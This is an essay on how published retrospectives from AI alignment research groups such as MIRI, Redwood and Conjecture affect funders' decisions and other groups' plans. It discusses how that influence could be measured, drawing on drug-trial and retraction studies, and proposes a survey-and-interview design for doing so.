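From 2016 to 2021, one donor published an annual review of AI safety charities that donors without a grantmaking staff could consult. Each review compared what the charities had produced that year with what they had spent. Some readers commented that the reviews had helped them decide where to give, so a review's assessment of a retrospective could have affected donations.

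The 2020 edition went against MIRI, but for a different reason. The reviewer thought well of MIRI's staff and of the little it published, but could not endorse funding a large organisation that had offered so little tangible evidence for years. MIRI had not yet announced that its 2017 research directions had largely failed. After it did, the reviewer added a short note on 25 December, saying they had not had time to absorb the news and leaving readers to judge it for themselves. The note also mistakenly described the failed work as agent foundations, a confusion that later appeared on the forum too.

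MIRI had already lost this donor's support because of its secrecy. The reviewer saw that refusing to fund secret work might push researchers to publish dangerous ideas to get money. But donors who took claims about secret work on trust could be funding charlatans.

The reviewer judged Ought on its published results, writing that the accuracy in its film-review experiment did not look very encouraging, but accepting that it was hard to know what score to expect from such a limited test. This is a clear example of a donor counting a group's own disappointing results against it. Ought probably lost no money as a result, because it was not asking the public for donations that year. By one reader's count, only four of the 17 organisations in the review were asking for them.

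The 2021 edition used the same comparison for the year beginning in December 2020, the month of MIRI's update. That comparison favours retrospectives with substantial new findings, such as Redwood's follow-up experiments, over an honest announcement with few details.

Later reviews had a different purpose. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* grouped work by research agenda, and Gavin wrote in it that it was not mainly meant to direct donations. It pointed donors towards Manifund, MATS, the Long-Term Future Fund and, for large amounts, Lightspeed Grants. Donors who followed this advice left specialists to judge individual projects, so a retrospective could affect where their money went only if it persuaded those specialists.

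### A warning about transparent architectures

Open Philanthropy's 2025 guide also discouraged some kinds of research. It marked a few areas with a dagger, which meant that proposals would face a high bar and that applicants with other options should choose something else. One was "more transparent architectures", which means designing AI models to be easier to understand, instead of trying to interpret ordinary ones afterwards.

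Open Philanthropy called the topic promising in the abstract but wrote that it had "historically exerted an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability". It added that it might not have the expertise to recognise a good proposal.

Applicants had to plan to eventually build a language model at least as capable as Pythia-70m, a small public model, and to investigate whether it was easier to interpret than existing models. Describing part of the model in ordinary language would not be enough to show this, because people can describe a matrix multiplication in words without learning what it is for. Applicants also had to say how much computing power they would need to find out whether the idea worked at all.

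MIRI's 2017 programme had a similar aim, since its most ambitious goal was a transparent alternative to the standard way of training AI. Open Philanthropy had helped pay for MIRI's work in those years and may have had the programme in mind, but it named neither MIRI nor any other failed project. The earlier attempts it mentioned included one by Anthropic researchers, who had tried to make a standard kind of language model more interpretable without making it less capable. Their work was much closer to what applicants were likely to propose than MIRI's search for a new way of building AI.

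In the same guide, Open Philanthropy linked to Redwood's retrospective when it recommended Ziegler's argument about competence. A funder can easily credit a specific argument, but may have no single source to cite for the impression that an area keeps disappointing people, because that impression builds up from many projects and conversations. Retrospectives with few details, like MIRI's, are more likely to contribute to such an impression than to supply an argument, so they could influence funders more than the citations suggest. However, the warning isn't evidence that MIRI's update had any effect.

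Open Philanthropy was also responding to negative results that were not retrospectives. Before DeepMind announced its cutback, Open Philanthropy had listed several defects of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in the guide and said it preferred projects that departed substantially from existing methods to ones that slightly improved standard scores. For practical uses of a model's internals, it required comparisons with the best methods that ignore them. It cited a study in which adjusting SAE features to reduce bias worked no better than changing the prompt. DeepMind's post can't have prompted these rules, although Smith and colleagues later gave similar advice.

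Other funders did not have to share the view that transparent architectures were a poor bet. A few months later, UK AISI invited proposals for alternative ways of building advanced AI. Leo Gao's team at OpenAI had modest success training models to be easier to interpret. Open Philanthropy had discouraged work in that area, but OpenAI did not need its grants.

### What the published reasons leave out

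Funders usually write their reasons after they have decided, and for an audience that includes the grantee. Staff at MIRI, Ought and Redwood saw at least some of Open Philanthropy's grant pages before publication. This helps prevent errors but also discourages blunt criticism. The annual donor review likewise went to many of the charities in draft, and its writer admitted to being too averse to conflict to criticise weak research openly.

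Funders also learn a lot in private. Open Philanthropy planned a yearly phone call with Stuhlmüller, at which Dewey and a technical adviser would ask how the research had gone, whether any important plans had changed, and whether other researchers were noticing Ought's work or building on it. The calls were therefore meant to cover much of what a good retrospective would tell the public. Open Philanthropy could have raised or cut its support because of the answers without mentioning them in the reasons it gave.

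General support grants reveal even less about a funder's reasons, because they pay for an organisation rather than a project. A funder that thought adversarial training had failed might still give Redwood millions to do something else, and a funder that wanted adversarial training to continue might give the same amount. Both would call the grant general support.

The published lists also show rewards better than penalties, because a refused application normally leaves no public record. A group that gains a funder's trust by being candid may later appear in a list of grants, while one that loses trust that way may receive nothing. The Survival and Flourishing Fund does allow recommenders to publish their own assessments if they protect applicants' privacy and other recommenders' anonymity. Those assessments could show whether anyone had counted a retrospective for or against a group, even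 if the group received no money.

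## How the influence could be measured

Funders rarely wrote down why they gave money, so finding out whether retrospectives change other groups' plans would require other evidence. Citations, forum links and course reading lists are easy to collect but reveal little about anyone's reasons. Interviews reveal more, but they depend on memory and honesty. A researcher would also have to estimate what the other groups would have done without the retrospective. Economists have studied a similar problem in medicine, where the records of failed work are much better.

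### Citations and forum links

Scholarly databases count citations by matching the reference lists of papers, and they mostly leave out forum posts. A database that covered only papers would miss all 11 posts on the forum LessWrong that link to the retrospective dmz wrote for Redwood. One of those posts, a copy of Open Philanthropy's guide for applicants, is the best evidence that anybody used the retrospective.

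A researcher who learned something from the retrospective might well cite Redwood's earlier paper instead, because academic reviewers are more used to papers than to forum posts. The database would then record a citation to the paper, which is the more optimistic of the two documents.

Forum links fill part of this gap, and they come with dates. But a simple count would give Open Philanthropy's guide the same weight as a list of voting results, and it would include Redwood's own original report, which is one of the 11 posts. It would also leave out discussion of the retrospective in papers, podcasts and private chats. A researcher could read all 11 posts in a day and separate those that only mention the retrospective from those that use it, which would be far more informative than the total.

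### Courses, announcements and job moves

BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, publishes recordings of its course texts, including Redwood Research's original report on the injury classifier and Barnes and Christiano's report on obfuscated arguments. Some students on these courses are choosing their first research topic and may not publish a paper for years, so a citation count would miss any effect on them.

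It matters which text a course uses. BlueDot, for example, recorded Redwood's original report, not the retrospective. Its description of the recording repeats Redwood's note that the report was too positive and directs listeners to the later post, but they would have to look it up themselves. A reading list also doesn't show who did the reading or what they thought of it. BlueDot could learn more by asking students, before and after they read one of these texts, what they hope to work on.

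A group's announcement that it is changing direction is the most direct public evidence that a retrospective influenced it, because the announcement may include the group's reasons. However, a group may drop a project without announcing it, and a group that does explain itself may choose reasons that will sound good to funders and colleagues.

Job adverts are dated, and a group that pays for a new post is probably serious about the work. But an advert for someone to study disagreement among data labellers would show that the group had become interested in the problem, but rarely why. Staff moves are even harder to interpret, since people also change jobs for the pay, the city or a better manager. Grant records have a similar weakness, because they show amounts much more reliably than motives.

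Surveys of the whole field could show whether an agenda was growing or shrinking. Arb Research has reviewed technical AI safety three years in a row. For the 2025 edition, it processed every alignment paper on a major preprint site, every Alignment Forum post and a year of Twitter posts, and it published its data and code. It also tracks work that did not succeed.

Arb Research's staffing estimates are too rough to reveal most changes. It put the number of people working full time on making models forget specific knowledge at between 10 and 50, so the true number could fall from 45 to 15 without leaving that range. Arb Research also admits that it mostly captures work researchers can already write papers about, so it would probably miss a project that a group dropped after two months.

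Asking researchers directly whether Redwood's retrospective influenced them has different problems. Some may say yes to seem well read or open-minded. Others will have absorbed the lesson and forgotten where they found it.

### A before-and-after comparison

Numbers from several years can help separate the effect of a retrospective from wider changes in the field. As an invented example, suppose that alignment researchers wrote 400 papers in the year before a group published a retrospective on its agenda and 600 in the year after, and that nobody published a retrospective on a second, similar agenda.

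| | Year before | Year after | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda with a retrospective | 48 papers (12%) | 42 papers (7%) | −5 points |
| Similar agenda without one | 40 papers (10%) | 48 papers (8%) | −2 points |

The second agenda lost two percentage points, and we can estimate that the first would have lost the same without the retrospective, perhaps because newer topics were attracting people. The estimated effect of the retrospective is therefore −5 − (−2) = −3 points. If the first agenda had lost only two points, it would have had 10% of the 600 papers, or 60, which is 18 more than it had. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It uses shares here because the field grew, so the second agenda produced eight more papers than before even though its share fell.

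The estimate is right only if both agendas would have changed by the same amount without the retrospective. Data from earlier years can partly test this. If the first agenda had already been losing three points a year relative to the second, the retrospective may have had no effect. But a new AI model that made only the first agenda obsolete could produce the same numbers, and this would not show up in the earlier data.

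Private sharing also undermines the comparison. If the group had shown colleagues a draft well before publication, and some of them had dropped the agenda as a result, the agenda's share in the first year might have been 12% instead of 14%. The comparison would miss that two-point drop and understate how much people had learned from the group's experience.

The comparison could also overstate the effect of publication. Papers take months to write, so if people changed their plans after reading a draft of the retrospective, the drop in their papers might not appear until after it was published. The comparison would then count their earlier decisions as effects of publication.

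A retrospective's influence can be hard to date because some people read it before it is published. Besides Holden Karnofsky, dmz thanked three people for detailed feedback on a draft of Redwood's retrospective. One of them, Oliver Habryka, later praised the retrospective in a public review. A researcher who treated that review as a reaction to the published post would misdate when Habryka learned of its contents.

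Choosing a comparison agenda is also difficult. People who leave the first agenda may well move to the most similar one, which would raise its share and make the gap between the two exaggerate the retrospective's effect. The gap would understate the effect if the retrospective made readers doubt both agendas.

Even without these problems, 1,000 papers would be too few. If each paper's topic were independent of the others, the margin of error would be about 5.5 points, so the true effect could be anything from a loss of 8.5 points to a gain of 2.5. The real margin would be wider, because one team often writes several papers on the same topic.

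### What drug companies do when a rival fails

Drug development has far more data. *Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) examines whether companies were more likely to end a drug project soon after a competitor ended a related one. It covers 10,639 projects, each a drug intended for a particular disease, that entered the second phase of human trials between 1997 and 2014. This phase is usually a drug's first major test of effectiveness.

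The study used a more elaborate version of the before-and-after comparison. For each quarter, it compared projects whose rivals had failed within the previous two quarters with projects of the same age, for the same disease, that had no recent rival failures. It also distinguished rivals that treated the same disease from rivals whose drugs worked in the same way, for example by blocking the same protein.

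The failure of a rival's drug raised the rate at which companies ended their own projects by 109% when the rival's drug targeted the same disease through the same mechanism. An increase of that size would raise the average rate of 1.2% a quarter to about 2.5%. When the rival's drug used the same mechanism to treat a different disease, the increase was 17%. The failure of a drug that treated the same disease through a different mechanism made no clear difference on average.

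To check whether similar drugs were failing for the same reason at about the same time, Krieger repeated the analysis with only young projects. Most of these could not yet have had results of their own, and the effects were similar. Krieger also found no sign of extra terminations in the three quarters before a rival's failure became public. Any early leak of the news would have made the measured effect too small.

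Public statements would have revealed little of this influence, because drug companies only occasionally named a competitor's results as a reason for stopping. NewLink Genetics did so when it ended a melanoma trial "in the context of the failure of a competitor's trial" of a similar drug. The scarcity of such statements in alignment research is therefore only weak evidence that groups ignore one another's failures.

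Timing alone would overstate the influence. Companies ended 463 projects soon after a rival's project with the same mechanism failed. Krieger roughly estimates that if companies had not learned from such failures, there would have been only 129 fewer terminations in total, or about 5%, because many of the 463 projects would have ended anyway.

Some of the more detailed results suggest what to look for in alignment research. Companies whose drugs had reached phase 3, the last phase of trials, did not react to phase 2 failures, presumably because they already had better evidence of their own. Similarly, an alignment group with two years of results may have good reason to ignore a retrospective that would deter a group just starting. When the diseases differed, companies also reacted more strongly to several failures close together than to one. This makes it harder to attribute a change in research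 to a single document, such as DeepMind's post on sparse autoencoders, when several negative results appeared within months of each other.

The size of the effect among drug companies doesn't apply to alignment groups. Drug companies have to register trials publicly, and they report terminations in press releases, financial filings and lists of current projects. Commercial databases then collect the dates. Alignment groups have no such duty, so outsiders often can't tell when a project began or ended, or whether it existed.

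Even drug companies list some projects as active long after work has stopped. Krieger tried counting these as terminated, which raised the average termination rate from 1.2% to 4% a quarter but left the main results much the same. A study of alignment could similarly treat an agenda as abandoned after a year without any output. That rule would sometimes count secret work as abandoned, as it would have with MIRI's private research.

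Drug companies are also reacting mainly to the news that a rival has stopped. A scientific paper explaining why may appear years later, or never. A retrospective often provides the news and the explanation together, so Krieger's results can't show how much the explanation adds. Researchers could study this by comparing responses to detailed accounts, such as Redwood's, with responses to brief ones, such as MIRI's.

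### What retractions do to neighbouring research

A retraction is a public notice that a paper has been withdrawn by its authors or the journal. In *Retractions*, Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014) studied 1,104 retractions in the life sciences and measured what happened to other papers on the same subjects. They found these related papers through keywords assigned by professional indexers, and left out any that shared an author with the retracted paper. For comparison, they used the papers printed immediately before and after each related paper in the same journal issue.

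Citations to the retracted papers fell by 69% compared with similar papers. Citations to related papers fell by 5.73%, and the gap grew over the following years. The related papers had all appeared before the retraction, so their quality could not have changed. Citations to related papers did not fall in this way when the reason for the retraction cast no doubt on the results, as with plagiarism or a publisher's error.

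Azoulay and colleagues looked at new work on the subjects of the 589 retracted papers whose results were clearly unreliable. Their estimates imply that the number of new papers fell by about 27% compared with similar fields, and that funding from the US National Institutes of Health fell by about 74%. The funding figure probably exaggerates the loss. The researchers counted a grant only if it led to a related paper within three years, so some of the fall in funding may reflect the fall in papers.

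Scientists might have left these fields because they learned that the ideas were less promising, or because they feared for their reputations. Azoulay and colleagues found some evidence of concern about reputation. Citations to related papers fell by about 8% after deliberate deception but did not fall on average after honest mistakes. Scientists at companies, who probably worry less about academic status, hardly reduced their citations to related papers.

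A retrospective is much more like an admission of an honest mistake than an exposure of fraud, so the most relevant result is that there was no fall after honest mistakes. The margin of error still allows a fall of about 6%, so a modest effect is possible. A retrospective can also cover more ground than a retraction, which withdraws one paper and may leave the rest of a subject intact. MIRI's leaders, for example, lost hope in a whole set of research directions.

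Citations can also mislead about what people are working on. Azoulay and colleagues warn that authors sometimes leave out a related paper to make their own look more original, and may find this easier when that paper is close to a retracted one. In alignment research, an agenda could gain citations after a retrospective because other groups cite it as a warning. Detecting a 6% fall in citations in the life sciences took about 170,000 papers, far more than anyone could collect on a single alignment agenda.

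### Retrospectives that left no trace

Both studies began with a list of failures and then looked for responses. Someone who begins with the responses can easily overestimate how common they are. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two out of 40 retrospectives redirected another group. A researcher who chose the five with the liveliest discussions might include both and conclude that 40% of retrospectives redirect other groups, when the true figure is 5%.

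Lesser-known failures may have less influence, even on people who could learn from them. *The Impact of Failure and Success Experience on Drug Development* found that biotech firms pay too little attention to less conspicuous failures. If alignment groups do the same, a sample of famous retrospectives would be especially unrepresentative.

Other failures are never written up publicly. *The Career Effects of Scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2015) found that after a scientist had to retract a paper, citations to that scientist's earlier work fell by about 10%. Admitting that a project disappointed is much less serious, but a group that expects even a small penalty may prefer to stay silent. The groups with the most embarrassing failures have the most reason to stay silent, and their failures may be the ones other groups most need to know about.

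This silence probably deprives other researchers of useful information. *The Value of Failures in Pharmaceutical R&D* found that later inventors cited patents from failed drug projects less often than patents from successful ones, but more often than patents with no information from trials. People may therefore learn something from a documented failure, although drugs that reached trials may also have been more promising to begin with.

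### Conjecture's first eight months

Conjecture's retrospective is another useful test because its reception was modest. Conjecture is a London alignment company that raised about $10 million in 2022, mostly from commercial investors. In *Conjecture*, published that November, Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) wrote that most of the company's efforts "have not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem".

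Conjecture reviewed its work project by project. Its interpretability team had proposed analysing neural networks through geometric regions called polytopes instead of individual neurons, but the method had so far been of negligible practical use. A popular essay on language models as simulators had not helped more experienced researchers, who already had their own intuitions about the models. Refine, an incubator for independent researchers, had failed to produce radically different research agendas, and Conjecture did not plan to repeat it.

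Leahy and colleagues also regretted spending months polishing research and making it easier for funders to understand. They decided to work in shorter cycles, publish sooner and seek more money from investors and products. They encouraged other groups to share short experiments as well. Another group could have acted on any of these lessons.

The retrospective received 180 points and nine comments on LessWrong. On the Alignment Forum copy, Neel Nanda strongly agreed that interpretability researchers should publish small results, but he had already tried to lower his own standard and admitted that he still mostly put off publishing. Ben Pace said he had earlier advised Conjecture to publish its ideas so that others could evaluate them, so on this point a reader may have influenced the company. Alex Flint asked how the team chose topics for two-week projects. None of these commenters described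 a decision that depended on the retrospective.

The Alignment Forum lists two posts that link to Conjecture's retrospective, one of which is Conjecture's own hiring announcement. The list leaves out the longest response, *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, perhaps because it first appeared on the EA Forum. Its anonymous writers, who had earlier criticised Redwood, credited Conjecture with admitting several mistakes but disagreed about others. Leahy and colleagues thought they had polished their work too much, while the critics found many of the posts hard to understand and evaluate.

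The critics advised people not to work at Conjecture, and advised funders not to give it more money until it had addressed the critics' concerns. They based this advice mainly on their own view of Conjecture's research, its leaders' inexperience and its chief executive's trustworthiness. Their post mentions the retrospective. It is unclear whether anyone followed the advice.

Staff moves could easily be misread as evidence of influence. Several of Conjecture's interpretability researchers left after it changed direction again, towards AI systems that imitate human reasoning. They included Lee Sharkey, who had contributed to the work on polytopes. The critics linked the departures to that change, but someone who saw only the dates might connect them with the retrospective.

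Conjecture had also tried to influence other groups by publishing its rules for handling dangerous research ideas. By the time of the retrospective, Leahy and colleagues knew of one other organisation that had adopted similar rules privately, but none that had done so publicly. This example concerns a policy rather than a retrospective, but it shows that a search of public documents can miss a group that changed.

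### A feasible study

A better study would begin by collecting every retrospective from a fixed period, before anyone looked at how each was received. LessWrong's *Postmortems and retrospectives* page is a convenient starting point, though it also includes posts on other subjects, such as an online study hall and a device for removing carbon dioxide from air. The EA Forum has a page of the same name for reflections on what went well, what didn't and why.

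These pages would miss some retrospectives because they depend on people labelling posts correctly. On LessWrong, Conjecture's retrospective has the label but Redwood's does not. The researchers would also need to search forum posts and organisations' websites for phrases such as "lessons learned" and "fell short". They should record how much detail each retrospective gives and whom it thanks for reading a draft. They would also need a list of failed projects without retrospectives. Arb Research's record of work that did not succeed would help them compile it.

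Next, the researchers would ask every alignment organisation once a year how it divided its staff time among a fixed list of agendas and what it planned for the following year. The answers would be more precise than an outsider's estimate of 10 to 50 people. The plans would be especially valuable because they would show whether a group already planned to drop an agenda before a retrospective appeared. Small groups might worry about revealing their plans, so the researchers would have to keep individual answers confidential and publish only totals.

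They would then interview someone who makes research decisions at each organisation. With roughly 70 organisations, most of them very small, one or two people could do this in a few months. The interviewer would first ask which projects the group had started, stopped or resized that year, and then why, without naming any document at this stage. An unprompted mention of a retrospective would be much better evidence than recognition of its title on a list.

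The interviewer would wait until afterwards to show a list of retrospectives and ask which ones the person had read, when they had first heard the main lesson, and from whom. The list should include one or two invented titles to show how often people claim to have read things they haven't. Comparing people who saw a draft with those who saw only the published text would help separate the effect of publication from that of private conversation. Interviews with grantmakers could follow the same order.

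A study like this could find cases of redirection that nobody had announced, but it could not measure precisely how common they are. If it covered 30 retrospectives and found none that had redirected another group, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%.
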